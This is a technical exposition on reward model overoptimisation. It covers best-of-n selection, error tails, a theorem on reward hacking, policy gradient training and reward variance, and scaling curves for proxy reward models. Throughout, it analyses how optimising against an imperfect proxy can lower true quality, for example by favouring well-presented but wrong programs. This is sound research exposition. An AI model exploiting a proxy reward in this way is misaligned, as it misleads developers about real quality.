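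### Gains when errors are normal

How much does an imperfect reward model gain from selection? The simplest case is the joint normal model that linked correlation to accuracy. Put the proxy and gold rewards for one prompt in standard units, with correlation r. An output whose proxy reward is p standard deviations above average then has an expected gold reward of rp. If mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, the selected output's proxy reward averages mₙ, and so

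$$\text{expected gold gain} = r\,m_n.$$

| n | mₙ | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.8 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.87 | 3.17 |
| 255 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.26 | 4.55 |

At n = 16, selecting with the better reward model (80% pairwise accuracy) raises gold reward by 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 for the weaker one (67%). The selected response beats a single sample about 87% of the time with the better model, 74% with the weaker one, and 94% with a perfect one.

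The weaker reward model can match the better one by choosing from more samples, but it needs many more because the expected maximum grows only about as fast as the square root of log n. It needs about 255 samples to match the better model's gain from 16, which takes about sixteen times as much compute to generate and moves the outputs much further from the reference policy. To match the better model's gain from 64 samples, it needs more than 6,000. A better reward model is therefore most useful to a developer who already draws many samples.

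In this model the gain rises with n for any positive correlation, so overoptimisation never happens. It does happen in some experiments, such as those where Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in best-of-n selection with small proxy reward models. Errors that are not normally distributed explain this, especially errors among the highest-scoring outputs.

### Why a large n depends on the top scores

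Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of outputs at quantile u of the proxy reward. If the reward model is good, the curve rises from left to right. A particular sample at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n samples could be the winner. The average gold reward of the selected output is therefore

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

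This identity holds for any kind of error if ties are negligible. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of overoptimisation on it.

The weight nuⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. Half of the time, the selected response comes from the top 16% of scores at n = 4, the top 4% at n = 16 and the top 1% at n = 64. If two reward models have the same curve except in the top 0.1%, their results can differ by at most 1.6% of the full range of gold reward at n = 16, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000.

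A fault confined to a reward model's highest-scoring outputs barely affects its pairwise accuracy. Suppose an invented reward model ranks outputs perfectly except that those in its top 1% are worthless, so that Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it. This model orders 98% of random pairs correctly. The average gold reward of the output it selects rises from 0.49 for a single sample to 0.81 at around n = 10, then falls to 0.51 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256. Someone who tested the model only at small n would have no reason to suspect the fault.

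The value of one more sample follows from the same reasoning. The new sample changes the result only if it beats the current best, and the change in gold reward is then the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The current best is below a given level u with probability uⁿ, and the new sample is above it with probability 1 − u, so

$$V(n+1)-V(n)=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), close to where the current best is likely to be. If Q never falls, no term is negative, so extra samples never hurt on average. V can decline only if Q falls somewhere, and the position of that fall roughly determines how large n must be before V declines.

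### How the shape of the errors matters

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward has a maximum. An extremely high proxy score could then come from a good output with a large error or a bad output with an even larger one. The shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely, and Gui and colleagues work out the main cases.

If the errors are normally distributed, a bad output needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same high score, and this becomes relatively less likely as the score rises. The highest scores therefore come from the best outputs, and V(n) rises towards the maximum gold reward, though very slowly.

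With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. Beyond some point, a higher score therefore provides no further evidence of quality, and the gain from more samples levels off. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are correct, a correct answer adds one point to the score, and the Laplace errors have a scale of one point. The highest-scoring answer is then correct at most 73% of the time, however many samples are drawn.

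Heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a Student's t distribution, are occasionally enormous. Among very large errors, one that is a point larger is almost as likely, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. As n grows, V(n), the average quality of the selected answer, eventually falls back to the average for a single sample. If V(n) is above that average for some n, there is a best n, and drawing more samples than that lowers quality. When answers are right half of the time and errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best n is 11.

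The worst case is when the reward model's errors vary most on the worst outputs. Those outputs then get the most extreme scores, even if every error is normally distributed, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. This might happen if developers trained the reward model mostly on good outputs, leaving it little basis for scoring strange ones.

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 samples and with correlations between proxy and gold reward from 0.5 to 0.95. Under very heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32. The drop in gold reward between that peak and n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. The better reward model therefore made the decline later and smaller but did not prevent it. In a simulation with larger errors on worse outputs, a reward model with a correlation of 0.8 ranked 83%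 of pairs correctly. The gold reward of the outputs it selected peaked at n = 32 and was 0.60 standard deviations lower at n = 512.

If even a tiny share of a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normally distributed, the heavy-tailed errors will eventually dominate the top scores as n grows. A curve that is still rising at the largest n tested is therefore not guaranteed to keep rising at larger n.

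### A theorem about inevitable decline

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem under the name "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It covers selection methods with a single setting, such as n, that controls how strongly they favour high scores. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The proxy rewards of the policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Replacing each score with its quantile achieves this without changing the order.
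- Raising the setting shifts probability consistently towards higher scores. Going from n₁ to a larger n₂ multiplies the density at u by (n₂/n₁)uⁿ²⁻ⁿ¹, which rises with u as required.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting also rises with the score. For best-of-n it is 1/n + log u, which does.
- The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

According to the theorem, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Only a rise followed by a fall is reward hacking in the usual sense, so the theorem's name overstates its conclusion. A decline is not inevitable if gold reward keeps rising up to the top of the proxy's range.

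The claim that average gold reward has at most one turning point as n grows is also too strong. Suppose gold reward is 0 for outputs in the bottom half by proxy score, 1 for those from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0.2 from the 90th to the 99th, and 0.7 in the top 1%. This example satisfies all four assumptions, yet average gold reward rises to 0.68 at n = 4, falls to 0.36 at about n = 30, and then climbs back towards 0.70. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

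Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more turning points than Q(u), a weaker rule that covers this example. If Q has a single peak, V has at most one peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps. If Q has several turning points, that n may not be the best.

### Declines in real candidate pools

Whether gold reward declines in practice depends on the reward model, the task and the number of samples. Khalaf and colleagues tested very small reward models on very large pools of outputs. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each proxy scored 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts. In some of these runs, gold reward rose and then fell as n increased.

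Gui and colleagues tested larger reward models with fewer samples, on tasks where a program can check the answers. In their first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems from the MATH-500 test set and 1,319 easier problems from GSM8K. Four reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored each answer, once with the question and once without it. When the question was included, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each test set, showed a statistically clear decline.

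When answers were scored without the question, accuracy clearly declined at larger n in one case. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model did best at n = 4 on MATH-500, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers had dropped by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 points less often than average. When the question was included, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

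An unfamiliar format may have caused much of the failure in the original answer-only test, which presented the answer as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the drop shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Giving the reward model a question that belonged to a different answer produced a drop of 1.0 point, also within chance. Both results count against the explanation that a reward model can't judge an answer without its question. Results with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model still improved up to n = 256 without the question.

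Length bias does not explain the failure either, because the answers Tulu scored highest in the failing test were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

The second experiment used the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 32 answers to each prompt from one of four language models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. For each of the 65 combinations, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers with the share among all 32. The top four had a lower share in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

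| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Selecting with Nemotron, InternLM2-7B or Starling made results worse from the second sample onwards, so a developer would have done better not to use them. The evidence for the other two is weaker.

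The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them had valid syntax, a description of what the function does and an explanation outside the code. This suggests, but does not prove, that the reward models favoured presentation over correctness. The four programs that Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when the policy was Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less often when it was Claude 3 Haiku. A value of n that is safe for one policy may therefore be harmful for another.

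All six failing reward models ranked these programs at about chance level or worse, so measuring ordinary accuracy on the right task would have identified them. Given one case where a limit on n helped on fresh prompts and one where it did not, accuracy correctly predicted which was which 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the measure based on the top four. Reward models that are accurate overall but fail at the very top are possible in theory and appeared in the simulations, but they did not cause the clear failures in these pools.

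The two sets of experiments are compatible. The larger reward models ranked at most 256 samples per prompt, and only 32 in the second experiment, while the tiny proxies ranked thousands. If a reward model were wrong only in the top 0.1% of scores, the selected answer would come from that range about 3% of the time at n = 32, 23% at n = 256 and more than 99% at n = 5,000. The checkable tasks also exclude open-ended writing, where a bad answer may have more ways to earn a high score.

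## Training a policy against a reward model

Policy optimisation uses its compute before any request arrives, changing the policy's weights until a single output tends to score well. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, but policy optimisation also depends on how far apart they are.

### One step of training

Most training methods repeat the same cycle:

1. The policy writes one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch.
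2. The reward model scores every output.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the score of any output that has become more probable than it was under the reference policy. This leaves R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).
4. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, which estimates the reward to expect for that prompt. The difference, A = R − b, is the output's advantage.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

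β, written as λ in some papers, is the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty in step 3, averaged over the policy's outputs, is β times the KL divergence. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the penalty crucial because a policy trained without it starts to write incoherent text. Whether it also prevents overoptimisation is a separate question.

The update in step 5 follows the policy gradient,

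$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and ∇ log π is the direction in which changing them raises the output's log probability fastest. The baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy. If every output for a prompt scores between 99 and 101, an update without a baseline pushes up all the sampled outputs almost equally, good or bad. Subtracting 100 leaves only the differences.

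### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO use the scores

Early RLHF projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which treats every token as a separate decision. The reward model scores only the finished output, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial output. A token's advantage depends on how much better the outcome is than the critic predicted. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio at once. PPO can require four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model.

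Ahmadian and colleagues argue that many of PPO's components are unnecessary for a policy that already writes well. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did not meaningfully change learning. A basic policy gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without a critic. It treats the whole output as one decision, samples G outputs for each prompt and uses the average reward of the other G − 1 as each output's baseline. According to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), this saves memory and gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, s. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the two advantages are

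$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}(r_i-\bar r), \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

If four outputs score 3, 1, 1 and −1, RLOO gives them advantages of 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67, and GRPO gives them 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Dividing the scores by 100 also divides the RLOO advantages by 100 but leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap between scores, which can do harm when the scores are noisy. Chang and colleagues saw this in the web search stage of their Rufus-Air training recipe, where a language model graded answers and could give partial credit. If one answer in a group of sixteen beats the rest, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.75 whether it won by a full point or by a tenth of a point of doubtful partial credit. The team compared two runs that differed only in this division. The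 run without it did better at every matched evaluation, passing between 55.8% and 64.8% of held-out questions, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the run with it.

The methods also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it token by token, RLOO usually includes it in the reward for the whole output, and GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL penalties have become less common, and many developers turn them off when they train models to reason.

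### The exact solution

The cycle above tries to maximise the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, this objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum over all outputs, Z(x), makes it one:

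$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.

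If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. The policy that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found to be optimal for win rate has the same form, with an output's quantile in place of its score.

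Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this solution to train a policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z, and the Z term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. A developer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train directly on preference pairs.

The spread of the scores affects how far the optimal policy moves from the reference policy. If the scores of the reference policy's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy raises the average score by s²/β, at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). If two reward models rank every output identically, but s = 1 for one and s = 0.1 for the other, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy raises the average score by two standard deviations with the first model and by a fifth of a standard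 deviation with the second. A developer can compensate by lowering β, but developers usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts, so the policy rarely reaches the optimum and how fast it improves also matters.

### Why training demands more than selection

Best-of-n selection can return only what the original policy generated in n attempts. If an output has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it reaches the user at most 0.16% of the time at n = 16, however badly the reward model overrates it. Policy optimisation doesn't have this limit because it can raise the output's probability. Suppose the reward model scores that output 3 points above all the others and β is 0.2. The optimal policy then multiplies its odds by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, and produces it 99.7% of the time. The reward model's training data probably contained few outputs like it, so the model's scores for such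 outputs are among its least reliable.

Short training runs limit this danger. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that wrong scores barely affect training if the outputs that receive them are improbable enough at the start. But the initial probability the proof requires shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

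Each training update also mixes many prompts. With RLOO, if the scores for one prompt are ten times as spread out as those for another, the first prompt has roughly ten times the influence on the weights. A good reward model for training therefore needs large score gaps between outputs that differ greatly in quality and small gaps between those that don't. Pairwise accuracy, like any measure based only on order, does not measure this.

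### Why low reward variance slows learning

Razin and colleagues' central result is that the average reward takes a long time to rise by a given amount if the reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's likely outputs, is low. Small changes to the weights then hardly alter the objective, so the algorithm gets little indication of how to adjust them.

The reason is easiest to see for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output. With no KL penalty, the gradient for output y is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average score. Because no probability exceeds 1, the squared length of the whole gradient is

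$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. For a tabular policy, the time needed is at least a constant times Var^(−1/2), so cutting the variance by a factor of 100 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10. For a general language model, the bound is weaker, a constant times Var^(−1/3), and the same cut raises the minimum time by a factor of 4.6. Both bounds hold for gold reward as well as proxy reward, with or without a KL penalty.

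The general bound shows how the minimum time changes with variance, but it is of little use for estimating the actual length of a training run. The minimum is tiny because the bound's constant is divided by eight times the square of the maximum output length, which is about two million for outputs of 512 tokens.

*MMR1* (2025) proves a complementary result for the basic policy gradient method: the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance for that prompt. Zero variance is common in practice. For their web search stage, Chang and colleagues had the policy answer each candidate question eight times. It failed every time on 15.5% of the questions and succeeded every time on 31.4%. When all eight rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The team kept only questions that the policy answered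 correctly one to three times.

Adding random noise to the rewards does not solve the underlying problem. *ReDit* (2025) does this to raise the variance, reports much faster learning, and cites the theorems of Razin and colleagues in support. But noise that averages to zero changes neither the expected reward of each output nor the exact gradient. Those theorems concern the exact gradient, so any benefit must come from something they don't cover, such as how an algorithm handles groups with tied scores.

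### How a perfectly accurate model can train slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks outputs, while its variance depends on how far apart it scores them, so a model can be accurate with low variance or inaccurate with high variance. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, for any starting policy, training against some perfectly accurate reward model raises gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while training against some almost completely inaccurate one raises it fast.

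The slow model gives every output a score between 0 and 1/T, in the correct order. The variance of these scores is at most 1/T², so the time needed is at least proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The fast model gives one good output a score of 1 and all the others scores near 0, in the wrong order. With N possible outputs, it orders as few as 2/N of the pairs correctly. But if the KL penalty is weak enough, the good output's probability grows at a rate at least proportional to its own square, so the time needed is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is its starting probability.

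Multiplying the slow model's scores by T does not necessarily fix the problem. Razin and colleagues point out that the scores need not all be small. The model could give a high score to an output that this policy almost never writes, so its scores could be well spread in general but bunched together on the outputs this policy is likely to write. Scaling up rewards also did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. One reason they give is that scaling amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. Their optimiser, Adam, also adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, which largely cancels any uniform scaling.

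A similar construction shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Let A and B be two good outputs. One reward model gives a high score only to A, and another only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A, even if both policies start with the same average gold reward.

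These proofs make two main simplifications. They assume infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, whereas real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from samples. The proofs about accuracy and about different policies also assume a tabular policy, which doesn't generalize from one output to similar ones. The proofs show that such reward models exist, but they don't show that developers often end up with one.

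### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in real training by training the language model Pythia-2.8B against several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. They used ArmoRM to relabel UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained five proxy reward models on about 33,000 pairs each. The share of on-policy pairs in the training data ranged from 100% to 0% across the proxies.

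They made a sixth reward model, perfectly accurate but with very low variance, by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They put all the reward models on a common scale, then trained the policy with RLOO on 8,284 other prompts, using two outputs per prompt and β = 0.05. The results are averages over three runs.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gold gain after one epoch |
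|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

The ranks in the last column follow from the published rank correlations, which fit only one ordering of the six models. An epoch here is half a pass through the prompts.

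After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in gold reward, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.283. A simple average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured both on-policy and off-policy, had the highest correlation, at 0.940. Variance alone had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward.

Much of the negative figure for accuracy comes from one model, a perfect reward model that the researchers deliberately compressed, so the figure is not evidence that accuracy is harmful. The other five models are ordinary proxies, and they rank in the same order on reward variance and on-policy accuracy, so they cannot show which of the two matters more. The compressed model is also unusual in giving almost no signal on half of the prompts, so the policy learned mostly from the other half. With only six reward models, a correlation of 0.834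 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.98.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four other settings with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | On-policy accuracy and gold gain | Combined measure and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
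| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

Variance predicted how fast proxy reward rises well in most settings, but it predicted gold reward much less well outside the main experiment. The combined measure was a better predictor of gold reward, except in the last setting, where the five proxies had similar variances. These results fit the theory, which treats variance as a condition for learning quickly and does not address whether the policy learns the right thing.

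A developer has more reason to improve a reward model's accuracy when planning a long training run than when planning to stop early. During the first two epochs, training on some proxies raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. The gold reward had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of any ordinary proxy. With more training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, and in some cases it fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

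### Different policies, different reward models

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. The table gives the gain in gold reward for three of the policies, in standard deviations. Llama-3.2-1B appears in two versions, one fine-tuned by the researchers and one instruction-tuned by its developer.

| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
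|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |

A different reward model ranked first for each policy. Some differences are too small to mean much, such as the gap between the best two models for Pythia-1B. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger policy, all four gains lay between 0.091 and 0.099, and differences that small are within the variation between runs.

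RM-Gemma-2B shows that high reward variance does not guarantee a large gain in gold reward. It had the highest variance for every policy but the lowest on-policy accuracy. Training Llama-3.2-1B against it raised proxy reward by 0.898 standard deviations, the largest increase of the four, but gold reward by only 0.274, the smallest.

### When a wrong score helps

Some reward model errors can speed up training. Shang and colleagues trace this to outputs of middling quality. In their simplified setting, an output's probability is proportional to e^z, where z is the output's logit. During training, the logit grows at a rate of π(y)A(y), the output's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common output with a fairly good score can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare output with an excellent score.

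For example, suppose an excellent output has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818, so the advantages are 1.818 and 1.618. The mediocre output's logit nevertheless grows 89 times as fast at first. The policy comes to produce the mediocre output almost every time, and learning stalls because the reward hardly varies between samples. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a score of −1, the policy moves directly to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large, assuming exact gradients, a single prompt and no similarity between outputs. If the mediocre and excellent outputs are similar, making one more likely can also make the other more likely, and the delay may disappear.

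This suggests that pairwise accuracy should ignore a mistake if the worse output still scores below the policy's average, since training will usually make that output less probable anyway. Shang and colleagues tested this revised measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. The correction evidently leaves most of the differences between reward models unexplained.

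### A training recipe from 2026

The final stage of Rufus-Air shows how developers deal with some of these problems. Chang and colleagues wanted to make replies more concise, because earlier training had made them longer without making them proportionately more useful. They also wanted to discourage harmful or incoherent replies, which no earlier stage had explicitly checked for. They used GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and sampled five replies per prompt in batches of 768 prompts. They preferred GRPO to DPO because it let the reward model score the policy's current outputs instead of a fixed set of pairs.

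The choice of prompts made a large difference. The team started with 112,052 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Training on all of them damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following, so the team cut the set to 75,815 by removing examples with missing or degenerate responses. HelpSteer3, another public dataset, had more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score them reliably. Training on it raised proxy reward slowly and made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse.

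To keep replies short, the team subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong replies. The penalty grew linearly with length and applied only to replies with a positive score. Since the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, how many replies are penalized depends partly on where the reward model's zero falls.

The team released the model from iteration 29, when the policy had seen about 22,000 prompts (768 per iteration), less than a third of the set. During this stage, the policy's win rate on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. Scores on the instruction-following and maths tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

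## How reward model size and preference data limit the gains

A developer can improve a reward model by making it larger or training it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on how much each helps. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for how the gains grow with the amount of preference data.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. It labelled pairs of answers from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller proxies because these did little better than chance.

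They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold reward as the outputs moved away from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero and the standard deviation of gold reward to one. Because they found that a KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they ran PPO without one except when testing the penalty itself.

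### Two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The team fitted α and β separately for each method. From here on, λ is the strength of the KL penalty, which is different from this β.

The square root comes from the exact solution for policy optimisation. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy gains s²/λ at a divergence of s²/(2λ²). The gain therefore equals s√(2 KL), which is a straight line in d. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that no policy can exceed this line if the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than a normal distribution's. In both fitted formulas, α gives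 the initial rise and β bends the curve down.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) = 1.25. The peak is very flat. Best-of-64 already reaches 92% of the maximum, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 takes 43 times as much compute but lowers the gold reward by only 7%.

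The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the divergence. The gold reward at the peak is βd. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 0.5, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the maximum gold reward from 0.90 to 1.55.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

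Other groups have found similar curves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the main trends with publicly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They had difficulty seeing any decline in gold reward under best-of-n selection, even at n = 12,500, until they flipped a quarter of the training labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

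### What a larger reward model changes

For best-of-n selection, α and β changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, with β falling as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from a lower β.

If α is the same for all proxies, their curves cross at d = 1, and a larger reward model gives a higher gold reward only beyond that point. With α = 0.5 again, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the gold reward by about 10% at a divergence of 4, from 0.72 to 0.79, and from 0.40 to 1.55 at a divergence of 100. A developer who plans to optimise only lightly therefore has much less reason to use a larger reward model.

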